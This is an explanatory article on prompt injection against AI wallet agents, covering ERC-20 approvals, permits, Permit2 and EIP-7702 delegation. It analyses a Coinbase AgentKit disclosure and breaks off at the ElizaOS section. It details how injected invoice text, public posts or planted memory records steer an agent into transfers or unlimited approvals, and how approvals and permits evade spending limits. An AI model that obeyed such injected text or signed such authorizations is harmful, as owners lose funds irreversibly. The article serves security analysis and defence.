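# Prompt injection that makes AI agents send cryptocurrency or approve unlimited token spending

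## Wallets, tokens and AI agents that can sign transactions

Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes and a language model treats as an instruction. In a chatbot, it usually leads to a bad answer. When the model runs inside software that can spend cryptocurrency, the text can cause the software to send coins to the attacker or give the attacker standing permission to take tokens from the owner's wallet. Both attacks depend on ordinary features of blockchains and AI agents.

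### Accounts, keys and transactions

A blockchain is a public ledger maintained by many computers, with no bank in charge. Most research on these attacks concerns Ethereum and networks of the same design, such as Base, which was started by the exchange company Coinbase. Each account on Ethereum's ledger has an address, a string of 42 characters beginning with 0x, and anyone can look up the balance at any address. An ordinary account also has a private key, a secret number of 64 hexadecimal digits. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, explains that software computes a public key from the private key and the address from the public key, and that nobody can work backwards to the private key. The coins stay on the ledger, and the owner uses the private key to spend them, so anyone who copies the key can spend them too.

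The owner spends ETH by signing a transaction, a short record containing the recipient's address, an amount of ETH, an optional data field, limits on the fee, and a counter (the nonce) that prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction twice. The owner's software uses the private key to sign this record, and any computer on the network can check the signature without seeing the key. The documentation page *Transactions* describes an account that starts transactions as "managed by a human, not a contract", but the network can't check whether a human is involved. A transaction is valid if the signature and nonce are correct and the account can cover the payment and the fee, whether a person or a program signed it.

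The fee pays for computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. A plain transfer of ETH uses 21,000 units. In the documentation's example, Bob pays 200 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), so he spends 1.0042 ETH in total to send Alice 1 ETH. The network destroys most of the fee, and a small tip goes to the validator, the operator who adds the transaction to the ledger.

After signing, the software broadcasts the transaction to a pool of pending ones, where it waits until a validator puts it into a block. The block later becomes "justified" and then "finalized", after which only an attack on the whole network, costing many billions of dollars, could change it. The payment never passes through a company that could reverse it. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that cryptocurrency payments typically lack the dispute procedure that card issuers offer, and that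 the payer can usually recover the money only if the recipient sends it back.

### ETH, ERC-20 tokens and two kinds of wallet

ETH is the Ethereum blockchain's native currency and, according to *Technical intro to ether*, the only one accepted for transaction fees. Base also uses ETH for fees. Most other assets on these networks exist inside smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run when a transaction calls them. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) proposed the interface that most such tokens now share. An ERC-20 contract keeps a table of balances and offers a fixed set of functions. Calling "transfer" moves the caller's own tokens, while "approve" lets another address, the spender, move them up to an amount called the allowance. USDC, which Circle issues and pegs to the dollar, works this way.

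Sending ETH and sending a token are different transactions. For ETH, the recipient's address goes in the recipient field and the amount in the value field. For a token, the recipient field holds the address of the token's contract, and the value field normally holds zero. The data field contains the transfer instruction, which is four bytes that identify the function, followed by the payee and the amount as long padded numbers. A human reader sees only a run of hexadecimal digits. Developers call it "blind signing" when someone approves such data without being able to tell what it will do. A newer format, ERC-7730, lets wallets translate the data into a plain sentence.

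*ERC-20 Token Standard* lists functions called "name" and "symbol" that return text. Whoever creates the token contract chooses that text, so an agent that lists the tokens in a wallet reads text from strangers.

A wallet is the application through which an owner uses an account, though writers on agents often use the word for both. In the simplest kind, a single key controls everything. *Account abstraction*, also from Ethereum's documentation, explains that only someone with the key can use such an account, and that they can do anything the network allows. In a smart-contract wallet, a contract holds the assets and its code decides which requests to carry out. The owner can set it to require several signatures for a large payment or to deal only with trusted addresses. Since an upgrade to Ethereum in 2025, a one-key account can also delegate to such code. The rules apply to every transaction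 that goes through the contract, whether a person or software composed it.

### What a wallet agent is, and what people use it for

A language model on its own only generates text. An agent is a program that runs the model repeatedly and acts on some of its output. The model generates a tool call, which is a structured request such as "transfer" or "approve" with the details filled in, and the surrounding software carries it out. A wallet agent has four parts: the model, its context (all the text the model receives at a given moment), the tools, and the software that signs transactions. Toolkits such as Coinbase's AgentKit and the open-source framework ElizaOS supply most of these parts ready-made.

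Agents vary in how closely a person supervises them. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of blockchain agents, distinguishes agents that answer questions about a wallet, agents that carry out explicit instructions, and agents that pursue a goal over many steps, such as keeping a portfolio in balance. A later survey, *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for systems that hold assets or payment credentials and transact without human approval of each transaction. It uses "co-pilot" for systems where a person confirms every payment. The distinction matters for prompt injection because a co-pilot's user has a chance to notice a wrong recipient.

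Most of the payments that analysts can count are tiny purchases of online services. They run over x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025. A program requests a web resource, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay. An intermediary then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis showing that x402 payments on Base had passed a cumulative 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that over 87% were for less than 10 cents. Developers load a wallet with USDC, and the agent buys computing power, live web data or code tools without asking anyone to approve each purchase. In late 2025, the median wait between funding a new wallet and first paying from it was 73 days.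 By the third quarter of 2026, it was only 18 minutes.

These counts overstate the role of AI, because an ordinary script leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent does. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) put x402 payments on three blockchains at about $52.7 million since May 2025. After removing self-payments and other flows that did not look like trade, Hodge attributed 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million to agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. Both ends of that range may be too low, because the method treats an address that keeps paying one fixed price as a script, and many agents may pay that way.

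Wallet agents also handle tasks where single payments can be much larger. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) mentions treasury bots that pay invoices and trading assistants that rebalance holdings. Paying invoices is dull, routine work that an owner would gladly hand over.

### One invoice, from text to confirmation

Suppose a company's bookkeeper types "pay this invoice" and attaches a supplier's bill for 500 USDC. In a typical agent the following happens:

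1. The software assembles the context. It contains the agent's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's sentence, the text of the invoice, any stored notes that look relevant, and a description of each tool.
2. From this the model generates a tool call: "transfer", with USDC as the token, 500 as the amount, and the address printed on the invoice as the recipient.
3. Conventional code converts the tool call into a transaction. It addresses the transaction to the USDC contract and writes the function, the supplier's address and the number 500,000,000 into the data field (the contract counts in millionths of a dollar). Then it adds the next nonce and the fee limits.
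4. A signing component applies the private key. Some designs check the transaction against a policy at this point, or show it to a person.
5. The software broadcasts the signed transaction. A validator includes it in a block, the USDC contract moves 500 from the company's balance to the supplier's, and in due course the block becomes final.
6. The agent reports success and, if it has a memory, stores a note of the payment.

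Step 2 is the only step that involves anything like judgement. Everything after it is mechanical, unless step 4 includes a check. The two most important facts in step 2, the amount and the address, come from an attachment that someone outside the company wrote. The agent cannot simply ignore the attachment's contents, because it needs them to do the job.

### Where an attacker's text gets in

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, give a compact description of the problem. They write the agent's context as

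c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is data from outside (web pages, documents, replies from other services), k is fixed background knowledge, and h is the stored history of past interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given c, and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker adds text to some part of c so that an action the owner would never have sanctioned becomes the likely choice. It is worth noticing what the formula lacks. The choice depends on the context as a whole, and nothing in it guarantees that the owner's sentence outweighs a sentence in the attachment. Developers can label outside text as untrusted, but whether the model respects the label is again a matter of probability.

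The three kinds of injection differ in the part of the context that the attacker reaches.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the prompt, p, by talking to the agent as a user would. If only the bookkeeper can write to the company's agent, an outsider can't do this. If the company also lets suppliers talk to the agent through a chat window, a stranger can use that window to tell it to pay the invoice to a different address.

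In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instruction is in d, the outside data that the agent reads. In this case the bookkeeper and the request are both honest, but the invoice contains an added instruction to send the money elsewhere, perhaps in print too faint for a person to notice. The same instruction could be on a web page that the agent opens to look up the supplier, or in the name of a token in the wallet. The boundary with direct injection is not always clear. Patlan and colleagues class a public reply on the social network X as outside data, although an agent whose task is to answer such replies handles them much as it would a user's request.

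Memory injection puts false information into h. Some weeks before the payment, the attacker plants a record saying that the supplier has a new address. This may require access to the agent's database, through a break-in, careless permissions or an insider, or it may only require sending a message that the agent saves. When the bookkeeper asks for the payment, the software retrieves the false record along with the true ones. The request and the invoice contain nothing malicious, so examining the invoice afterwards would not reveal the attack. The false record stays in place for later invoices until somebody deletes it.

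Ordinary invoice fraud is similar to prompt injection, but it deceives the agent about a fact instead of giving it instructions. For example, a forged bill that only lists the attacker's address might fool a human clerk just as easily. A planted note about a "new address" can be described as either, and the attacker receives the money in both cases.

### Why keeping the key from the model does not help

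An obvious precaution is to keep the private key out of the model's context, so that no prompt can extract it. In ElizaOS, plugins, the modules that carry out tool calls, use the key, and it never enters the model's context. This matters because a thief with the key to a one-key account can empty the account at once from any computer.

But none of the attacks on the invoice involves the key. In each one, the attacker changes the recipient in step 2, and steps 3 to 6 then run as designed. The signature is genuine, so the network treats the transaction as valid. Patlan and colleagues draw the same conclusion about ElizaOS, where isolating the credentials keeps them from leaking but does not stop an attacker from tricking the model into a plugin call it should not make. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) likens signing power to a bearer asset, which gives control to whoever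 has it. Someone who can steer the agent's decisions can use that power without having the key.

Where the key is kept also matters because it determines whether the agent can bypass checks on its transactions. In the design that Ghosh proposes, a separate program, the guard, holds the key and checks every transaction before signing. Ghosh assumes that an attacker can reach anything the agent reads, so the agent may propose any transaction. The agent cannot sign without the guard, so whether the attacker's payment goes through depends on which transactions the guard refuses. A guard that signed every well-formed request would sign the attacker's payment too.

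## Why a transfer is lost once and an approval keeps the wallet exposed

An injected transfer takes money that is in the wallet when the transaction runs. An injected approval moves nothing when the agent signs it, but it lets the attacker's address withdraw tokens later, in one or more transactions, up to the approved amount. This difference comes from the code of token contracts and applies equally when a person signs by mistake.

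### How an allowance works

An ERC-20 contract keeps a table of allowances beside its table of balances. For each pair of owner and spender, the entry is the number of tokens that the spender may still move out of the owner's wallet. It starts at zero. Because each token has its own contract and its own table, an approval for USDC gives the spender no access to any other token. Three functions deal with allowances:

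- The owner calls "approve" with a spender and an amount. The contract writes the amount into the table, replacing any earlier figure for the same spender. No tokens move, and the owner pays the transaction fee in ETH.
- Anyone can call "allowance" with an owner and a spender to read the current figure. The call changes nothing, and a wallet or website can make it without sending a transaction, so it costs no fee.
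- The spender calls "transferFrom" with the owner's address, a recipient and an amount. The contract checks that the owner has enough tokens and the spender enough allowance. It then moves the tokens to the recipient and subtracts the amount from the allowance. Whoever sends the transaction pays the fee.

Approvals suit applications such as exchanges that run as smart contracts. To sell tokens there, a user first approves the exchange's contract and then sends a second transaction requesting the trade. During the trade, the contract calls "transferFrom" to collect the tokens. The user pays the fees for both transactions. An attacker needs the user to send only the approval. If the approved spender is an address that the attacker controls, the attacker can send the "transferFrom" transaction, pay its fee and choose the recipient. The user doesn't have to sign anything else or be online.

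Vogelsteller and Buterin recommend that "transferFrom" fail unless the owner has "deliberately authorized" the caller. But a token contract can't check whether an approval was deliberate. It can check only the recorded allowance, which is the same whether the owner wanted the approval or hidden text in an invoice caused it.

An owner who changes a spender's allowance directly from one amount to another risks losing both. Suppose the owner cuts it from 1,000 to 200. Pending transactions are usually public, so the spender can see the change coming, collect 1,000 before it takes effect, and collect 200 afterwards. Vogelsteller and Buterin therefore ask wallet software to set the allowance to zero before setting the new amount, so that the owner can check in between whether the spender has already used the old allowance.

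### Unlimited approvals

An allowance is a whole number of up to 256 binary digits, so the largest one a contract can store is 2^256 − 1, or about 1.16 × 10^77. For USDC, which is counted in millionths, this is about 10^71 dollars. Developers use this number to mean "no limit". In the token code that OpenZeppelin publishes for other developers to build on, a withdrawal through "transferFrom" does not reduce an allowance of exactly this size. A slightly smaller allowance would shrink with each withdrawal but would never run out in practice. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, a study of approvals on Ethereum (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), also classes an approval for a token's whole supply as unlimited.

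Applications request unlimited approvals because an exact approval covers only one trade, and the user must sign another approval and pay another fee for the next. Wang and colleagues found that all 22 applications they examined requested unlimited approvals by default, and that about 60% of the approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021 were unlimited. Two of the applications, Curve and Yearn, showed users the amount of the current trade while preparing an unlimited approval.

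An honest exchange and a thief may therefore both request unlimited approval, so software that checks an agent's transactions can't treat an unlimited amount as proof of an attack. It also has to identify the spender. Even an honest spender can become dangerous later. In February 2021, a hacker exploited a flaw in Furucombo, a legitimate trading application, and took more than $15 million in tokens that users had approved the application to spend.

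Some tokens support a safer kind of approval that lasts for a single transaction, under the ERC-7674 standard. OpenZeppelin supplies code for it. But these tokens still have the ordinary "approve" function, and an attacker can write injected text that tells the agent to use that function instead.

### ETH cannot be approved, but WETH can

An attacker can't obtain an allowance over ETH in an ordinary account, because the network itself keeps ETH balances and there is no token contract on which to call "approve". *Wrapped ether (WETH)*, a page on Ethereum's website, explains that ETH is older than the ERC-20 token standard and doesn't conform to it. Applications that expect ERC-20 tokens use WETH instead. An owner who deposits ETH in the WETH contract receives the same amount of WETH, an ERC-20 token, and can exchange it back. The contract held about 3% of all ETH in circulation in mid-2025.

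WETH has the usual "approve" and "transferFrom" functions, so wrapping ETH to trade it also exposes it to an injected approval. An allowance doesn't cover the ETH that the owner keeps unwrapped for fees, though an injected transfer could still take it.

Smart-contract wallets can also grant lasting permission to spend ETH, similar to a token approval, within any limits the wallet's code enforces. Uniswap's *ERC-7914* describes a function that lets the company's Smart Wallet approve other accounts to spend ETH. MetaMask's *Use native token permissions* describes ETH permissions with a fixed total, an amount that renews each period, or an amount that accrues over time.

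### How much money an approval exposes

The two checks in "transferFrom" determine how much a spender could take at any moment. The spender can't take more than the allowance or more than the owner has, so

amount at risk = min(allowance, balance)

Wang and colleagues define the amount at risk for one owner, one spender and one token. If the owner has 1,000 USDC, an unlimited approval puts all 1,000 at risk, and an approval for 200 puts 200 at risk. Either of two spenders with unlimited approvals could take the full 1,000, but they could not take 2,000 between them. The amounts at risk do add up across different tokens, because each token has a separate balance.

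The formula describes a single moment, and both of its terms change. Wang and colleagues put a wallet with an open allowance and no tokens at "low risk", rather than no risk, because the spender can take tokens as soon as they arrive. If the owner spends nothing in the meantime, the most that the spender can take over a whole period is

total loss = min(original allowance, starting balance + later receipts)

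Each withdrawal uses up part of a limited allowance, so the total taken can never exceed the amount originally approved. If the allowance is unlimited, the attacker can take all of that token the wallet holds or receives until the owner revokes the approval.

Suppose a company's wallet holds 1,000 USDC and receives 400 a day from customers. The attacker takes whatever is available as soon as it arrives, and the company revokes any allowance only after the attacker has taken the tenth day's receipts.

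| What the injected text obtains | Taken at once (USDC) | Total loss (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer of the whole balance | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approval for 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approval for 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Unlimited approval | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The unlimited approval costs 1,000 + 10 × 400 = 5,000. The approval for 3,000 runs out with the fifth receipt. The approval for 200 does less damage than the transfer, so approvals are not always worse. The unlimited one is so costly because each day's delay in revoking it adds another 400, whereas the loss from the transfer is the same whether the company notices it in an hour or a month.

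This comparison assumes that the injected text works only once. A false record in the agent's memory might make it send away each day's receipts, and the company would again lose 5,000. Deleting the record or switching off the agent would stop those losses, but neither step would stop an attacker who had an allowance.

The attacker may also wait. If the company leaves its money in the wallet, a single withdrawal after the tenth receipt takes the same 5,000, and until then the balance looks exactly as the company expects. Waiting is risky because the company might spend the money or find the approval first. Withdrawing early reduces that risk but shows up in the balance.

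Thieves exploited unlimited approvals before anyone connected language models to wallets. Wang and colleagues describe UniCat, an application that in 2020 promised users large profits for depositing UNI tokens and asked them to approve it as a spender. Its developers used a hidden function to steal more than $140,000 worth of UNI. Because the approvals were unlimited, the developers could take tokens that users had kept in their own wallets.

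### What ends an allowance

The basic "approve" function has no end date field. Under the standard, an allowance falls only when the spender uses it or the owner sets a lower one, and setting it to zero revokes it. Closing the session, deleting the agent, correcting its instructions, clearing its memory or installing a better model does not change the allowance. If the attacker calls "transferFrom" a week later, the contract checks the request against the recorded balance and allowance and still transfers the tokens. x402warden's *Prompt Injection in Agentic Payment Frameworks* (2026), a post from a research blog on agent payments, makes this point about injected approvals, calling an unlimited one a route for theft that "survives the session".

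Taking away the agent's right to use the wallet also leaves any approval it has already granted in place. The blockchain LUKSO has accounts in which the owner can give each application, or "controller", its own permissions and withdraw them in one transaction. LUKSO's *Stop Granting Standing Allowances to Token Contracts* acknowledges that withdrawing a controller's permissions stops it from granting new allowances but leaves existing ones open until the owner revokes them separately. This admission is more credible because the document promotes LUKSO's own design as an improvement on ERC-20.

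Replacing the private key does not cancel the allowance, because a new key means a new address and so a new account. Moving the tokens there protects them, but the allowance over the old account remains, so the spender can take tokens that arrive there later. If the company in the example moved its 1,000 USDC in time but left its old address on its invoices, it could still lose 400 USDC a day. Emptying the old account of ETH would make matters worse, because the company needs ETH there to pay for an ordinary revocation, while the attacker pays the fee for a withdrawal.

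### Why a limit on outgoing money can miss an approval

Suppose the company's wallet software adds up the day's payments before signing and refuses to let more than 100 USDC leave in a day. It would refuse an injected transfer of 1,000 USDC. But it would sign an unlimited approval, which counts as zero because the transaction sends no ETH and moves no tokens. Software that also simulated the transaction and compared balances before and after would not detect the approval either, because the only change would be the fee.

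Once the agent has approved the spending, the company's software can't block the withdrawal, because the attacker signs the "transferFrom" transaction with a different key and sends it straight to the network. The attacker can therefore take all the wallet's USDC in one day without the software recording a violation of its daily limit of 100 USDC.

A spending limit can avoid this by counting the approval itself. In Circle's wallets for agents, an approval of USDC counts toward the limit at its full amount when the agent submits it. Circle also warns in its documentation that a spender can use an existing allowance without passing through Circle's checks, so the limit has to be in place before the agent grants the approval.

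### Permits

Some tokens let an owner create an allowance without sending a transaction. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) proposed a function for this called "permit". The owner signs a message containing the owner's address, the spender's address, an amount, a nonce and a deadline. Anyone can then submit the message to the token contract. The contract sets the allowance to the stated amount if the signature is valid, the nonce is the next one in the owner's sequence and the deadline has not passed. The submitter pays the fee, so the owner does not need to hold any ETH.

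The deadline limits only when the signed message can be submitted, not how long the allowance lasts. If an agent signs a permit on Monday with a deadline of Tuesday and the attacker submits it on Monday night, the allowance stays open after Tuesday until the spender uses it up or the owner revokes it. The signer can also set the deadline to the largest possible number, which according to Lundfall creates a permit that effectively never expires.

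A permit that the attacker has not yet submitted is harder to find than an approval. It exists only as a signed message that the attacker holds, and the token contract still shows an allowance of zero. Setting the allowance to zero does not cancel the permit, because "approve" does not change the permit nonce. The owner can cancel it by signing another permit with the same nonce and submitting that one first. Otherwise the attacker can use the permit until its deadline.

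Permits differ between tokens. The permit in DAI, a token pegged to the dollar, has a yes-or-no field instead of an amount, so the owner can grant only an unlimited allowance or none. The Stake token uses the same message format but applies the end date to the allowance itself, so "transferFrom" stops working after that date. Many tokens have no permit function. According to OpenZeppelin, smart-contract wallets such as Safe cannot sign these permits, so an attacker who controls an agent with such a wallet cannot use a permit to gain an allowance.

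For an agent with an ordinary account, a tool that signs messages can be as dangerous as one that sends transactions. If the owner guards only the tool that sends transactions, an attacker can still obtain an allowance through a signed message, and the agent won't have sent a transaction that anyone could notice.

### Permit2 and its expiry dates

In 2022 the exchange developer Uniswap released Permit2, a shared contract that brings signed approvals to any ERC-20 token. ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit* describes it as an intermediary for tokens that lack a permit function. The owner first makes an ordinary approval with Permit2 as the spender, then signs separate permissions for individual applications, and Permit2 collects the tokens for those applications. Reynolds and Pomerantz (2023), writing for Uniswap, say this avoids a new on-chain approval for every application.

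Permit2 involves two permissions that last for different lengths of time. The first is the token's approval of Permit2, a plain ERC-20 allowance that, according to Uniswap, typically stays valid indefinitely. The second is the permission Permit2 then gives an application, which can have an end date. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* lists the amount, the expiration of the permission and the deadline for submitting the signature as separate fields. If the expiration is zero, the permission lasts only for the block in which it takes effect. Permit2 also has a mode for single payments, in which each signature works once and leaves no allowance.

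The expiry date protects the owner only if the owner, or software that the attacker can't influence, chooses it. Permit2 stores the date as a number of seconds and allows dates almost nine million years away. It treats an amount of 2^160 − 1 as unlimited. An attacker who can make the agent sign a permission can ask for the latest possible date and an unlimited amount.

For a spender who acts through Permit2, the amount at risk has three terms:

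amount at risk = min(permission in Permit2, token's allowance to Permit2, balance)

The exposure ends when the permission expires. The owner can end it sooner by cancelling the permission in Permit2 or by revoking Permit2's approval for the token. Revoking the approval also cuts off every other application that relies on Permit2 for that token, and it leaves the attacker's permission in Permit2's records until it expires. If the owner approves Permit2 again before then in order to trade, the attacker can resume taking tokens.

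Permit2 can also widen the damage from one signature, because a single signed message can grant permissions for several tokens, while an ordinary approval covers only one. If the owner has already approved Permit2 for all of those tokens, one signature obtained through prompt injection could expose them all. A list of the wallet's token allowances would show Permit2 as the spender, as it does in legitimate use, so the owner would have to check Permit2's own records to find the attacker's address.

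### Delegating a whole account

The broadest lasting authority an owner can grant is over the account itself. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) defines the delegation feature that Ethereum added in 2025. The owner signs an authorization naming a contract's address. Once someone includes it in a transaction and pays the fee, the network writes a pointer to that contract into the owner's account. From then on, calls to the account run the contract's code with the account's powers.

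The feature allows an approval and the spending of it to happen in one transaction, which removes one reason to leave an allowance open, and the code can restrict an agent to a daily budget. But the network places no limits on the code, which Buterin and colleagues write has "unrestricted access to the account". If the attacker chose the contract, it can send away the ETH, transfer every token and grant new allowances, including over money that arrives later. This exposes ETH, which an ordinary account cannot grant an allowance over. Before the change, an ordinary account's ETH balance could fall only through a transaction the account had sent, but a delegated account can lose ETH when somebody else calls it.

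A delegation lasts until the owner replaces it or clears it by authorizing the zero address. The designers first planned to remove the code after each transaction, but they let it persist because they wanted people to adopt well-built wallet contracts and feared that a temporary version would encourage one-off scripts. The delegation stays in place even if the rest of the transaction that installed it fails, so an error message does not mean that the account is safe. An authorization that nobody has submitted yet contains the account's current nonce, so it becomes useless if the account sends another transaction first.

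The original private key still controls the account, so the owner can use it to clear a hostile delegation. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would let wallet code permanently disable that key. If it were adopted, an attacker's code running in the account could disable the key and leave the owner unable to remove the code.

Clearing the delegation does not undo what the delegated code already did. If the code approved the attacker to spend the wallet's USDC, the USDC contract still holds that allowance, and the owner must revoke it separately. Buterin and colleagues conclude that wallets must not let applications propose delegations, because few users can judge the code they would accept. An agent that reads strangers' text and has a tool for delegating to any address would likewise let those strangers propose delegations.

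## Demonstrations on Coinbase AgentKit and ElizaOS

Researchers have gotten agents built with two toolkits, Coinbase AgentKit and ElizaOS, to send cryptocurrency to addresses the researchers chose, and have published the transactions. The sums were tiny, and most of the coins were testnet coins, which have no value. In the AgentKit test, the instruction to pay was in a message from the agent's user. In the ElizaOS tests, it was in a stranger's reply on the social network X or in false history stored in the agent's memory.

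### The AgentKit test

x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack that the researcher reported to Coinbase on 24 February 2026 and published on 11 April. The report went through HackerOne, a service that passes outsiders' findings of security flaws to companies.

AgentKit is a library of ready-made tools that a developer connects to a language model. Coinbase's *Agents Actions* lists the three tools that an agent gets by default. One returns details such as the wallet's address, one returns the balance of the native currency, and one, native_transfer, sends that currency to another address. The other tools come in groups that developers must add themselves, including a group for ERC-20 tokens that contains "transfer" and "approve".

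The researcher built an agent on the pattern of Coinbase's quickstart, the short sample program that new developers copy. Its model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. LangChain, a common library for building agents, passed AgentKit's tools to the model, and the wallet was on Base Sepolia, the testnet of Base. The published run went as follows:

1. The program gave the agent a single user message. It named the transfer tool, a recipient and an amount, and told the agent to act immediately without asking questions.
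2. The agent looked up the wallet's balance, which was 0.0001 ETH.
3. The model generated a call to native_transfer for 0.00005 ETH, half of what the wallet held.
4. AgentKit carried out the call, and the transaction went through.
5. The agent reported that it had sent the money.

The agent needed no human confirmation between steps 3 and 4. It paid an obvious placeholder address, the programmers' joke word "deadbeef" repeated five times, without comment. The wallet's public history shows the same payment several times. The published code starts a new conversation for each run, so the attack did not depend on persuading the agent over many messages.

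Coinbase confirmed the finding, paid the researcher 2,000 dollars and rated the problem Medium.

The test shows that, in this setup, no person or program reviewed the payment after the model chose to make it. If the model generated a well-formed call, the payment went through. Replacing gpt-4o-mini with a better model would not change this, because it depends on the software around the model.

### What the AgentKit test did not try

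In the published test, the instruction to send ETH was in the user's own message, where the owner's real orders also arrive, so the test doesn't show that a stranger could have caused the payment. If the owner had typed the same words, sending the ETH would have been correct, and a more capable model would probably have sent it too. The test is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker can fool a model.

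A stranger would have to reach the same tool through a public chat window or through something the agent reads. The second route is plausible with AgentKit, because Coinbase's page for the Python package lists a tool that fetches recent posts that mention the agent's X account, and strangers can write those posts.

The security company Snyk raised the same concern in *coinbase-agentkit* (2026), its audit of an AgentKit "skill" (a packaged set of instructions that teaches an agent to use the toolkit). Snyk warned that the skill exposes an agent to social media posts while giving it direct access to money, and rated the overall risk medium. The audit identifies this dangerous combination of tools in the skill's documentation but doesn't report an attack through a post, so it doesn't supply the evidence missing from the AgentKit test.

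The disclosure also contains no transaction evidence of an unlimited approval, although its title mentions "Infinite Approvals" and x402warden reports that an injection could make the agent grant effectively unlimited ones. The transactions it presents are ETH transfers, and neither the code nor the printed output includes an approval.

The claim is still credible because, according to the researcher, a call to AgentKit's "approve" tool runs through the same path as a transfer, with no confirmation. Coinbase's sample setups for its own wallets also load the ERC-20 group, so a developer who copies one gives the agent this tool. But a model might respond differently to a request for an extremely large allowance than to one for a few cents' worth of ETH, and only a test with an approval would show whether it does.

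AgentKit's swap tool, which exchanges one token for another, automatically grants token approvals as part of a trade, so an owner who later looked for a malicious approval could also find legitimate ones.

The title's third claim is "Agent-Level RCE", or remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer. AgentKit has a group of tools for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server and control it, and one of them runs shell commands on the server. An attacker who could steer the model might use that tool to copy files or install software wherever the agent can log in. This is a serious possibility for an agent with such logins, but Coinbase's sample setups don't load the SSH tools, and the disclosure includes no example of a command that ran.

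### The dispute over the Medium rating

The researcher objected to the rating because the problem extends beyond the wallet to everything else the agent can do. The disclosure doesn't give Coinbase's reasons for choosing Medium, but several facts above support that rating. AgentKit is a toolkit, so each developer decides who can talk to the agent, what it reads, which tools it has and how much money is in its wallet. An attacker must first find a way to get text to the model. In the default setup, the attacker could then take only the native currency in that one wallet. In the published test, the person giving the order was in the owner's position, so the test didn't cross a boundary between users.

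The default setup can also support a higher rating, because the one default tool that changes anything sends money irreversibly, and nothing checks the call before it runs. In a companion post, x402warden argues that a framework has failed if a developer can follow its quickstart and end up with a vulnerable agent. That standard is reasonable because quickstarts are meant to be copied, and a beginner has little reason to suspect that the sample leaves out a safety check. The potential loss also grows with each tool the developer adds. With "approve", an attacker could keep taking tokens after the session ends, and with SSH, the damage could exceed the wallet's total value.

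Coinbase's Medium rating seems fair for the published test, in which an agent obeyed a message from its user. It seems too low for an agent that reads public posts, holds real money and has the "approve" tool. A toolkit's rating has to cover both cases, and a developer can't tell from "Medium" which one Coinbase had in mind. The researcher's objection relies on SSH, the part with the least published evidence. A stronger objection would have been that the transfer tool is on by default and that AgentKit also supplies the tools for reading strangers' posts.

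The researcher also makes two weaker points. One concerns AgentKit's tools for x402, the protocol for small online payments. An agent can pay the slow way, using one tool to get the price and another to pay, or the fast way, using a single tool for both. The fast tool's description includes the warning "Only use when explicitly told to skip the confirmation flow." The transfer tools have no such warning, and x402warden takes this as a sign that Coinbase understood the risk in one place and neglected it in others.

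That may be right, but the warning offers little protection because it is only text for the model to interpret. An attacker can write that the user has agreed to skip confirmation. Copying the warning into the description of native_transfer would not have changed how a tool call becomes a transaction.

The researcher filed the report 13 days after Coinbase launched a product called Agentic Wallets, and sees this as evidence of how quickly the danger appeared. Coinbase's *Changelog* confirms the launch date, 11 February 2026, but the report is about different software. The researcher tested AgentKit, an existing toolkit whose current Python version was already four months old when Agentic Wallets came out.

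### What has changed in AgentKit since the report

The package listings show no fix by the middle of 2026. DepScope's *coinbase-agentkit*, a page from a package-checking service, dates the last update of Python version 0.7.4, still the current version in May 2026, to 3 October 2025. As of June, Snyk's *@coinbase/agentkit* dated the newest stable release of the JavaScript package to 19 December 2025. Both releases came out before the researcher's report. Coinbase could have changed the code in its repository without a new release, but developers who installed the latest stable package would not have received the change.

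The changelog for Coinbase's developer products also lists no AgentKit fix between the report and 22 June 2026. It does list other safeguards, including rules introduced on 24 March for Embedded Wallets, which developers build into apps for their users. These rules can restrict recipients and cap the value of payments at the signing stage, but they apply to a different product and would not have stopped the transfer in the test.

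Rudneva writes in *Coinbase's AgentKit Vulnerability Enables Prompt Injection Attacks; Patch Released to Mitigate Risks* that Coinbase released a patch with better input checks and real-time monitoring. Rudneva urges users to install it but gives no version number and cites no announcement from Coinbase, and the package listings contradict the claim of a patch. Rudneva also warns of "active exploitation campaigns", although the disclosure describes only tests on a testnet. A developer who believed the article might try to update the package, find it already up to date and conclude that the agent was safe.

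When the researcher published the disclosure, it listed the flaw's CVE number (its identifier in the public catalogue of known software flaws) as pending. Three days later, the threat feed CraftedSignal listed the flaw, also without a number. CraftedSignal rated it critical, two levels above Coinbase's rating on the usual scale, and did not mark it as exploited.

The missing number matters because many developers rely on scanners that compare their packages with lists of known flaws. Snyk found no direct vulnerabilities on record for the JavaScript package, and DepScope labelled the Python version "safe to use". Neither result contradicts the disclosure, because the scanners check for recorded defects in a package, and the danger here comes from connecting a model that reads untrusted text to a tool that spends money. Snyk's audit of the skill checked for that combination and found it.

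It is also unclear what an ordinary patch would change, because native_transfer worked as designed. x402warden describes the problem as one shared by any framework that lets a model's choice of tool lead directly to a payment. Removing it would require a check that the model does not control, such as confirmation by a person or an allowlist of recipients.

### ElizaOS pays a stranger on X

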